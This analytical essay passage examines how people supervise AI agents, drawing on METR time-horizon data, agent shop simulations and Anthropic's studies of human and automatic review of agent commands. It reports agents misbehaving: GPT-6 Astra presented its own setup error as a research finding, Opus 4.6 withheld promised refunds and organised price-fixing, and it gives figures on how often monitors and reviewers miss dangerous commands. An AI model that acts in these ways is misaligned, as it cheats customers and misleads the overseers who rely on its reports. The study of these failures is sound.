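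It is less certain that the result applies outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces, and in 2020 they reported that the trade-off hadn't appeared among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Those operators had long training, many instruments and colleagues to talk to, any of which might have helped them keep track of what the automation was doing. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model against an earlier critic, David Kaber, and adjusted it to be more useful to designers. The dispute is partly about whether designers can rely on an average across very different jobs. The NASA psychologist Immanuel Barshi, citing work as recent as 2024, writes that automation surprises are still a problem in aviation.

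Despite this confusion, automation has made aviation safer, said Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, when he announced the Asiana findings (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). Airbus's accident statistics show lower fatal accident rates for each newer generation of jets, although newer jets also have better engines and warning systems. The effect of ground proximity warnings is easier to isolate. According to FAA figures, American airliners flew into terrain an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before the warnings became compulsory, and five times in total from 1975 to 1978. These warnings inform pilots but don't fly the aircraft, so they may bring some of the benefits of automation with less risk of confusion.

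Automation can make crews worse at recovering from serious trouble and still save lives by making such trouble rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews flying by hand get into serious trouble once in 1,000 flights and recover 99% of the time, so they crash once in 100,000 flights. If automation reduces serious trouble to once in 20,000 flights but crews recover only 90% of the time, they crash once in 200,000 flights. The accident rate halves even though a crew in trouble is ten times as likely to crash.

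### Agents with modes

Many AI agents, including coding agents, have modes too. In one, the user approves a plan; in another, the user approves actions; and in an automatic mode, the agent acts without asking. Depending on the mode, an agent told to "clear out the old tables" could list the tables it plans to delete, ask permission to delete them, or delete them immediately.

Permissions can also change without the supervisor noticing. Suppose the head of operations is testing the database migration on Friday, and the agent asks to delete a temporary table. They click "always allow deletions" to avoid twenty more questions. On Sunday night they still expect the agent to ask first, but it deletes the old database without asking. Degani and Heymann's check could find this mismatch, because the permission settings are a short list of states and a program outside the agent can enforce them.

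Beyond the settings, the comparison with autopilots is only an analogy. An autopilot in vertical speed mode follows rules that engineers wrote down, whereas a language model interprets its instructions, and nobody can list every possible interpretation as a state. An agent can be in the mode its supervisor expects and still misunderstand which tables "the old tables" refers to. Supervisors of office work also have more time than the Air Inter crew did, though they are probably doing something else. *AI and the ironies of automation*, by ufried, applies Bainbridge's paper to people monitoring AI agents, but the argument rests on resemblance, without an accident record like aviation's to support it.

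Airbus's fix should carry over fairly well to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on how the automation works. A confirmation that reads "delete all 400,000 customer records from the live system" is harder to mistake for a test than one that reads "run deletion script". The program that enforces permissions should count the records itself instead of displaying a number from the agent.

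## How long a task can AI agents carry through, and does that include strategy?

The rule for how often to check delegated work relied on one fact about the agent, its time horizon. To use that figure, a supervisor needs to know how METR estimates it and what kind of task it covers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that a program can score. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster.

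The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totaling over 2,500 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates.

Next, each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, an attempt succeeded if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

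Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

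If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was in the 2025 results, β is about 0.86. With that slope, the curve gives these task lengths for two agents:

| Chance of success | Agent with a 1-hour horizon | Agent with a 27-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 39 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 27 hours |
| 23% | 4 hours | 108 hours |

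### From one hour to 27

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which raises growth from about 3.4-fold a year to tenfold. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

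The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were consistently fast or slow for their profession, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Long tasks are also the hardest to time, because it means paying skilled people to spend days on them. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

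Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

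### Why 27 hours is not a safe run time

A 27-hour horizon means that the agent fails half the tasks that take a person 27 hours of work. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that this doesn't mean any shorter task can be delegated. Some work, especially work that is hard to check, is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

On the curve above, the 98% point for a 27-hour agent is 18 minutes, which illustrates how steep the curve is but shouldn't be taken as an estimate. According to the same author, measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. The logistic curve may also be too pessimistic about short tasks. METR (2026) later found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models and cut their 50% horizons by up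 to 35%.

The 27-hour figure also depends on whom METR timed, which was skilled people who were new to the task. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held for longer jobs, 27 hours would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work by an insider. So if the head of operations compares METR's horizon with the firm's own database engineer's estimate for the migration, the job will look much easier for the agent than it is.

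Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

None of these figures measures how much harm a failure does. An agent that gives up with an error message and one that deletes the wrong table both score zero. A supervisor deciding how long to leave an agent alone needs to know the rate of harmful irreversible actions (μ in the earlier calculation), which a success rate doesn't measure. The METR author expects that if a longer horizon halves the number of interventions an agent needs, its failures will be more complicated and each intervention will take a person longer.

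### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks mostly come with the strategic decisions already made. They measure how much tactical work an agent can carry through. That work can be demanding, since speeding up a program 30-fold takes a good deal of planning, but the agent doesn't have to decide whether the program is worth speeding up.

Most human projects that last months also involve other people, but none of the tasks in METR's suite as of January had any back-and-forth with a person. The METR author points out that this leaves it undefined whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

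Automatic scoring can miss a lot even when the goal is clear. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions in full, they found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes.

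Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable. The sample is small, the model is old and had basic tools, and both projects have stricter standards than most software does. Still, the comparison suggests that a test score doesn't measure whether other people can build on the work.

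METR's November 2026 report included some tasks that no program can score. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is closer to strategy than anything in the original 170 tasks, because the agent has to decide what is worth measuring.

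The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work than on work that needed judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

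GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the summary might have redirected a research programme because of this mistake.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard.

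### Running a shop

In some tests, an agent runs a business and sets its own priorities. Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs published in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. Each decision is simple, but it is hard to keep making sensible ones for months of simulated time.

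Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in most of its runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered, or got stuck on something irrelevant, and they rarely recovered. One tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the agent's working memory filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the cause.

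A harder version lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the $500 into about $8,000 on average, the best result at the time. Andon had estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Opus 4.6 stayed coherent, but it promised customers refunds and then kept the money, and in a variant with competitors it organised price-fixing. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it in effect chose its own limits instead of assuming the unwritten ones a human shopkeeper would have.

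In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in its first trial, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December, the shop had newer models, better tools and another AI agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credited much of this to fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI chief executive helped less, since it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law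 bans trading in onion futures.

Newer models have come out since and would probably run a shop better, but both tests set the purpose in advance and measure success in money. The models choose what to sell and whom to trust, which is roughly the operational level in military terms. They don't decide whether to open a shop.

### Three long projects

In 2026 people delegated much larger jobs to agents, and the agents finished them. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and described the work in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes converting Bun, a program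 that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust.

| Project | What the agents had to follow | Duration | People in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A published human proof | 11 days | One researcher |
| Finite simple groups | A human proof of about 15,000 pages | 24 days | Axiom Math's staff |
| Bun | About 535,000 lines of code in Zig | 11 days | One engineer |

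Dozens of agents worked on each of the two proofs. Agents with a 50% chance of finishing a 27-hour task completed all three projects, even though each project ran for far longer than 27 hours and involved far more than 27 hours of human work.

A reliable check on each piece explains much of this. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of proving a step, and a proof-checking program rejects every faulty attempt. If attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one valid proof 99.9% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent may keep making the same mistake, but a person or another agent can then divide the step into smaller ones. Without the checker, somebody would have to work out which of the ten answers to believe.

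People appear to have made the strategic decisions in all three projects. They chose the theorem or the new language and decided what would count as success. A published proof or a working program also already contained most of the steps. Following those steps took more than copying, as the work on finite simple groups exposed errors in the published arguments, though most were minor.

Some decisions, such as how to define the objects in a theorem, still need human attention. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Any mathematician can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is one line about whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and each needs a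 correct definition. If a definition is wrong, the checker could accept a valid proof of a theorem nobody intended, so definitions deserve more of a reviewer's time than the proofs built on them.

Bun had no equivalent of a proof checker for the whole program. The supervising engineer couldn't have read all 535,000 lines in 11 days, which would have meant reading 34 lines a minute, day and night. But the old program showed what the new one should do, so tests could compare the two. In the database migration, the old database could be used in the same way to check the records, but not the new layout.

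### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether it can automate AI research are misleading because they use verifiable tasks. In their own first open-ended tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that agents wrote.

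Those rejections are evidence of a gap, but one round of tests can't show that it is growing. That requires comparing rates of progress. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted these fields, where a program can check a model's answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can use those checks to assign rewards. If progress on harder-to-check work didn't speed up too, the gap has widened.

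Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations. This supports Kapoor and colleagues, although the ratios are hard to interpret because the companies and METR measured different tasks in different ways.

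By contrast, METR's 2025 paper rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as novelty and changing circumstances, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar pace on both kinds. METR's November 2026 report also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, though results were still poor. Part of the disagreement may be about what "growing" means. If the horizon goes from ten hours to twenty on tidy tasks and from one hour to two on messy ones, the gap grows from nine hours to eighteen, but the ratio stays at ten to one.

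Epoch's office tasks also suggest progress. When one of its researchers tried to automate his own job in February 2026, the AI failed every task. By October, models could meet most of the criteria on a broader set of tasks. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that work. Removing tasks that models can already do helps show what they still can't do, but it makes the average score a poor measure of their progress.

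Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a more favourable account of open-ended work in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked the model for the most impressive thing it could make for his newsletter's readers, and judged the resulting video creative and about as good as a human expert's work. This counts for more than another coding score because the model had to decide what to make, but it is one person's opinion of one piece. Mollick also found areas where the model fell well behind people.

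Decisions with long horizons are hard to verify almost by definition. If agents learn best where feedback is quick, they should be better at copying half a million records than at choosing a layout the firm can keep using for eight years. Simulation might weaken the link between long horizons and slow feedback, since Vending-Bench fits a year of trading into a single run. Games also provide quick feedback on long plans. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which early choices affect much later fights, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. A developer could train agents on simulated firms whose customers ask for new things every spring, but what the agents learned would apply to the firm in the example only as far as the simulated customers resembled its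 real ones.

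## Which decisions do people keep, and does their review catch errors?

If agents are better at copying records than at choosing a layout, supervisors have good reason to make choices like the layout themselves. Companies that make AI agents have published a good deal of data on who decides what, and it suggests that people keep most of the planning. There is much less evidence on whether people notice when an agent has planned or done something badly, and it isn't very encouraging.

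### Planning and execution in Claude Code

The largest study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions in which roughly 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session's transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It classed each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use or which commands to run). The model then credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

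On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Anthropic sees this as a clear division of labour in which people choose what to build and the agent works out how.

The averages fit that description, but they count every decision equally. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, and those could be the trivial ones or the most important ones. Some execution decisions also have long horizons. A firm that accepts an agent's choice of programming language may need staff who know it for the next ten years. The database layout could count as planning or execution, since it is both an approach and a piece of code. The model might also miss it if the agent copies the single address column from the old database without comment, because nothing in the transcript would look like a decision.

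Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took, such as reading a file or running a command, between user prompts. The average was around 10, though some prompts led to more than 100.

| Type of session | Claude's actions per prompt |
| --- | --- |
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | About 8 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | About 16 |
| User appears to be a novice at the task | About 5 |
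| User appears to be an expert at the task | About 12 |

When Claude did most of the planning, it took about twice as many actions per prompt as when the user controlled execution. If oversight matched the decision horizon, people would instead check in more often when the agent makes the far-reaching choices. This pattern may be harmless if people leave the planning to Claude mainly when little depends on the result, as with a single-use script.

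The difference between novices and experts is easier to defend, because experts can say more precisely what they want. Claude rated each user's expertise from how exactly they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating depends on the task, not the job title, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can specify which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

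Much of the gap in the table has other causes, such as the kind of work and the model used. After adjusting for these, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions. Over four steps that comes to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

Experts also got better results. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success when a model judges that the user got what they wanted and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a supervisor may need only a working knowledge of the subject.

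This is some evidence that knowing the subject helps people supervise, but models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A smooth session may make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards, so a migration that passed all its tests would count as a verified success even if it failed months later.

The study leaves out sessions in which Claude Code runs unattended, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of its use. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions, at least once the work has started. In ordinary conversations with Claude, people seem to keep about as much control as programmers do. Webull reports that Stanford researchers who used Anthropic's data found that users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations.

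### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, the one that found the longest runs nearly doubling to over 45 minutes, also followed how people's habits changed as they used Claude Code more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between prompts.)

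Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also expects the interruption rate to level off. It acknowledges that experienced users may instead interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. If their turns also last longer, they have more time to interrupt, so a higher rate per turn needn't mean a higher rate per hour. Counting interruptions also can't show how many were needed but never made.

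Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Of these, 32% were to correct Claude or supply technical context it lacked, 17% came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% were to change the requirements. People therefore interrupted far more often over how the work was going than because they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval before an action. This is relevant to the firm's option of telling the agent to stop at any decision with a long horizon. Agents already bring some choices of approach to their users, but nobody knows how many they made without asking, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

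### Inside the AI companies

Staff at the companies that build agents have delegated more than most people and should know the agents' weaknesses. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, most thought they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and they handed over tasks that were easy to check, low in stakes or boring (Anthropic, 2025). Between August and December, the average number of human interventions in the company's own Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

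A year later, people were delegating much more work to agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday by mid-August.

OpenAI says its people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted the text that agents produced by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That is consistent with people keeping the strategic decisions, but the volume of text is a poor measure of who decides, because a decision as short as "Use one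 address per customer" might take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

OpenAI also found that, over the preceding six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rate for such tasks is therefore partly due to their help and would probably be lower without it. But an intervention could mean correcting a mistake, supplying a missing password or changing their mind about what they wanted. The figure also excludes failed tasks, where a supervisor might have intervened too late or not at all.

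In September, Anthropic proposed three measures for AI laboratories in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of the research and development AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and where computing power goes. On the first measure, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, because an agent can lead an experiment from start to finish after a person has decided that it is worth running.

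Anthropic's staff keep the strategic decisions and are still busy. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of sessions employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

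The waiting would be longer if people read everything. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read one week's output from their agents:

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
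| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, with no pauses to think. An engineer who did nothing but read all week would get through about 9% of the text. The rest goes unread or reaches the engineer through a test, a summary or another agent. Employees build such tools, including agents that sort other agents' requests.

It would help if the agents' requests reliably showed how important they were. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares the agents to children who all ask with equal urgency, though some want a juice box opened and one is bleeding. A supervisor with a queue like that has to read the unimportant requests too in order to find the decisions that need more time.

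The lack of reading has not obviously harmed the code. Anthropic found that its staff deleted or reversed agent-written code at the same rate as code written by people, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. This is reassuring about errors that show up soon after a change, since many of them would lead to a deletion or reversal, but less so about long-horizon choices, because a bad layout that is too hard to remove counts the same as a good one in these statistics.

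All of this evidence comes from companies describing how well their own products work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the employment study shortly before an expected stock market listing. A company in that position would probably be happy to report that agents do a great deal of work. It has less reason to exaggerate how long they wait for people, so findings like the bottleneck are perhaps more believable.

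### What people reject

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one that deletes a folder). These requests are a form of action approval. Claude Code can also show the user a plan and wait for a decision.

People reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

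Most commands are harmless, so even perfect review could produce a 3% rejection rate. But many users' settings suggest that they would rather not review commands at all. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, much as the head of operations clicked "always allow deletions" on Friday. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

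The 39% rejection rate for plans may reflect better review than the 3% rate for commands. A plan is short and written for a person to read, and rejecting it wastes almost no work because the task hasn't started. But a plan also contains many choices, while a permission request usually contains one. If users objected to each choice in a plan 3% of the time, as often as they reject a command, and rejected the plan if they objected to anything in it, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 independent choices. The whole difference could therefore arise without anyone reading plans more carefully than commands.

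Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another style, or because seeing it reminds them of a requirement they forgot to mention. Such rejections help them work out what they want before an agent builds it, but are weak evidence that they would catch a mistake. If 20 out of 100 plans contain a serious flaw and users reject 39, the 39 could include all of the flawed plans or none of them.

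### A planted command

To measure whether reviewers catch errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. Anthropic did this for permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the purpose. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

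The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic ran the same commands past the automatic check in its "auto mode", a model that reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals allow a fuller comparison:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
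| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the automatic check had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of the ones it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. Two reviewers who tend to miss the same things provide much less protection than two who fail independently. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better than testers who saw every command, but the experiment didn't test that.

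Testers in Anthropic's experiment also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automatic check stayed constant. They may have been bored, or they may have reasonably come to expect harmless requests after seeing dozens of them. Some of the drop could also come from differences between testers, if the hastier ones went through more requests. A similar effect appears in visual search. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

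Low detection rates complicate the rule on how often to check. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the rule gave a check every 4.4 hours if each check catches every error. The interval falls to about 1.3 hours at a detection rate of 17%, and to about 40 minutes at 5%. These are not recommended intervals, because a proper 15-minute check should catch far more than a glance at a permission request. But under the rule, people who miss more errors have to check more often, and that may make them miss even more, since the testers who had already answered the most requests missed the most errors.

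The result may differ outside the experiment. The testers weren't guarding their own code, and people who are may be more careful. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them and hadn't spent months clicking "yes" on the same project, which may have made them more attentive than people are in everyday work. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Even if people guarding their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

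The automatic check's 89% detection rate needs more caution, because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result when it announced that the check would become the default. Anthropic presumably also designed the check and chose the commands with a similar idea of danger in mind. A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a check is good, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, has seen a blocked action in about 10% of sessions, so the check doesn't block everything, but this figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that approval fatigue is real and that the automatic check is the better option, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through.

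Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment and, unlike the experiment, covers people's own work. But the users had chosen their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions for less serious reasons, a smaller share of those sessions would contain serious harm even if auto mode were no safer.

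Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in auto mode unless the user had chosen something else, so many users now approve individual actions only as an exception. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but checking one deletion that is known to be dangerous is a different task from answering the fifty-first request of the afternoon. The case for a separate check before the old database is deleted on Sunday night depends on people catching more errors in that kind of review, which the experiment did not test.

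Neither the testers nor the program was checking for anything like the address column. Creating a table destroys nothing and stays inside the firm's own system, so an automatic check of this kind would rightly allow it. If anyone questions the layout before the agent builds on it, they will most likely do so when reviewing the plan.

### Mistakes in a plan

Experiments on plan review are harder to run because it is less obvious what counts as a mistake in a plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers compared the results when people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

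The agent worked well when it had a good plan and people were involved when needed during execution. But people were too ready to trust plans that sounded plausible. These results count against the simplest version of the proposal, in which a person approves the plan and then leaves. That person may approve a flawed plan because it reads well, and will be absent when needed during execution. The results also resemble the finding that people who let automation choose actions cope worse when it fails.

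The study is a limited guide to the database migration because the tasks were short, nobody's own money was at stake, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes in their plans, but they also write more convincingly, so the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Rarer mistakes are also easier to miss, as in the search for tools.

Supervisors can also review a plan more carefully than a permission request, because a plan arrives once and without time pressure. They can spend an hour on it or show it to a colleague. The 39% rejection rate shows that people don't approve plans by reflex, but not whether they reject the right ones. To find out, Anthropic or a customer could repeat the tester experiment with plans, giving half the reviewers a sound plan and the other half the same plan with one harmful choice in it. If reviewers rejected both versions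 39% of the time, their review would be catching nothing. If they rejected 20% of the sound plans and 60% of the flawed ones, it would be catching many of the flawed plans but also causing some unnecessary rework.

The outcome would probably depend on who reviewed the plan. The head of operations, who is thinking about immediate needs, might miss the problem even if the plan spelled out "store one postal address for each customer", but someone in billing who sends invoices to large clients could see it at once.

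## How do delegated choices come to settle strategy?

Suppose nobody from billing sees the plan, and the firm ends up with one address per customer. The managers still have the authority to make the strategic decision of which clients to pursue, but by spring they have fewer options than they thought. Several processes can lead to this result, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Choices that become expensive to reverse

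The layout became a commitment because other work was built on it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe what they call contingent delegation. A subordinate can start a project without asking, and the superior can stop it later, but stopping it causes some loss. A sensible superior then overrules the subordinate only when the gain is larger than that loss, and lets smaller mistakes stand.

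Their model has a fixed cost of reversal, but a database takes more work to change as time passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layout with several addresses per customer is worth 200 hours of work to the firm. Changing to it takes ten minutes on Friday, 20 hours on Monday and 600 hours in spring. The firm should change the layout if it notices the problem on Monday, but keep the single address if it notices in spring. Nobody weighed one address against several while the change was still quick to make. The people whose work made the change harder did nothing wrong, since anyone writing a new report in February was right to use the database as it stood.

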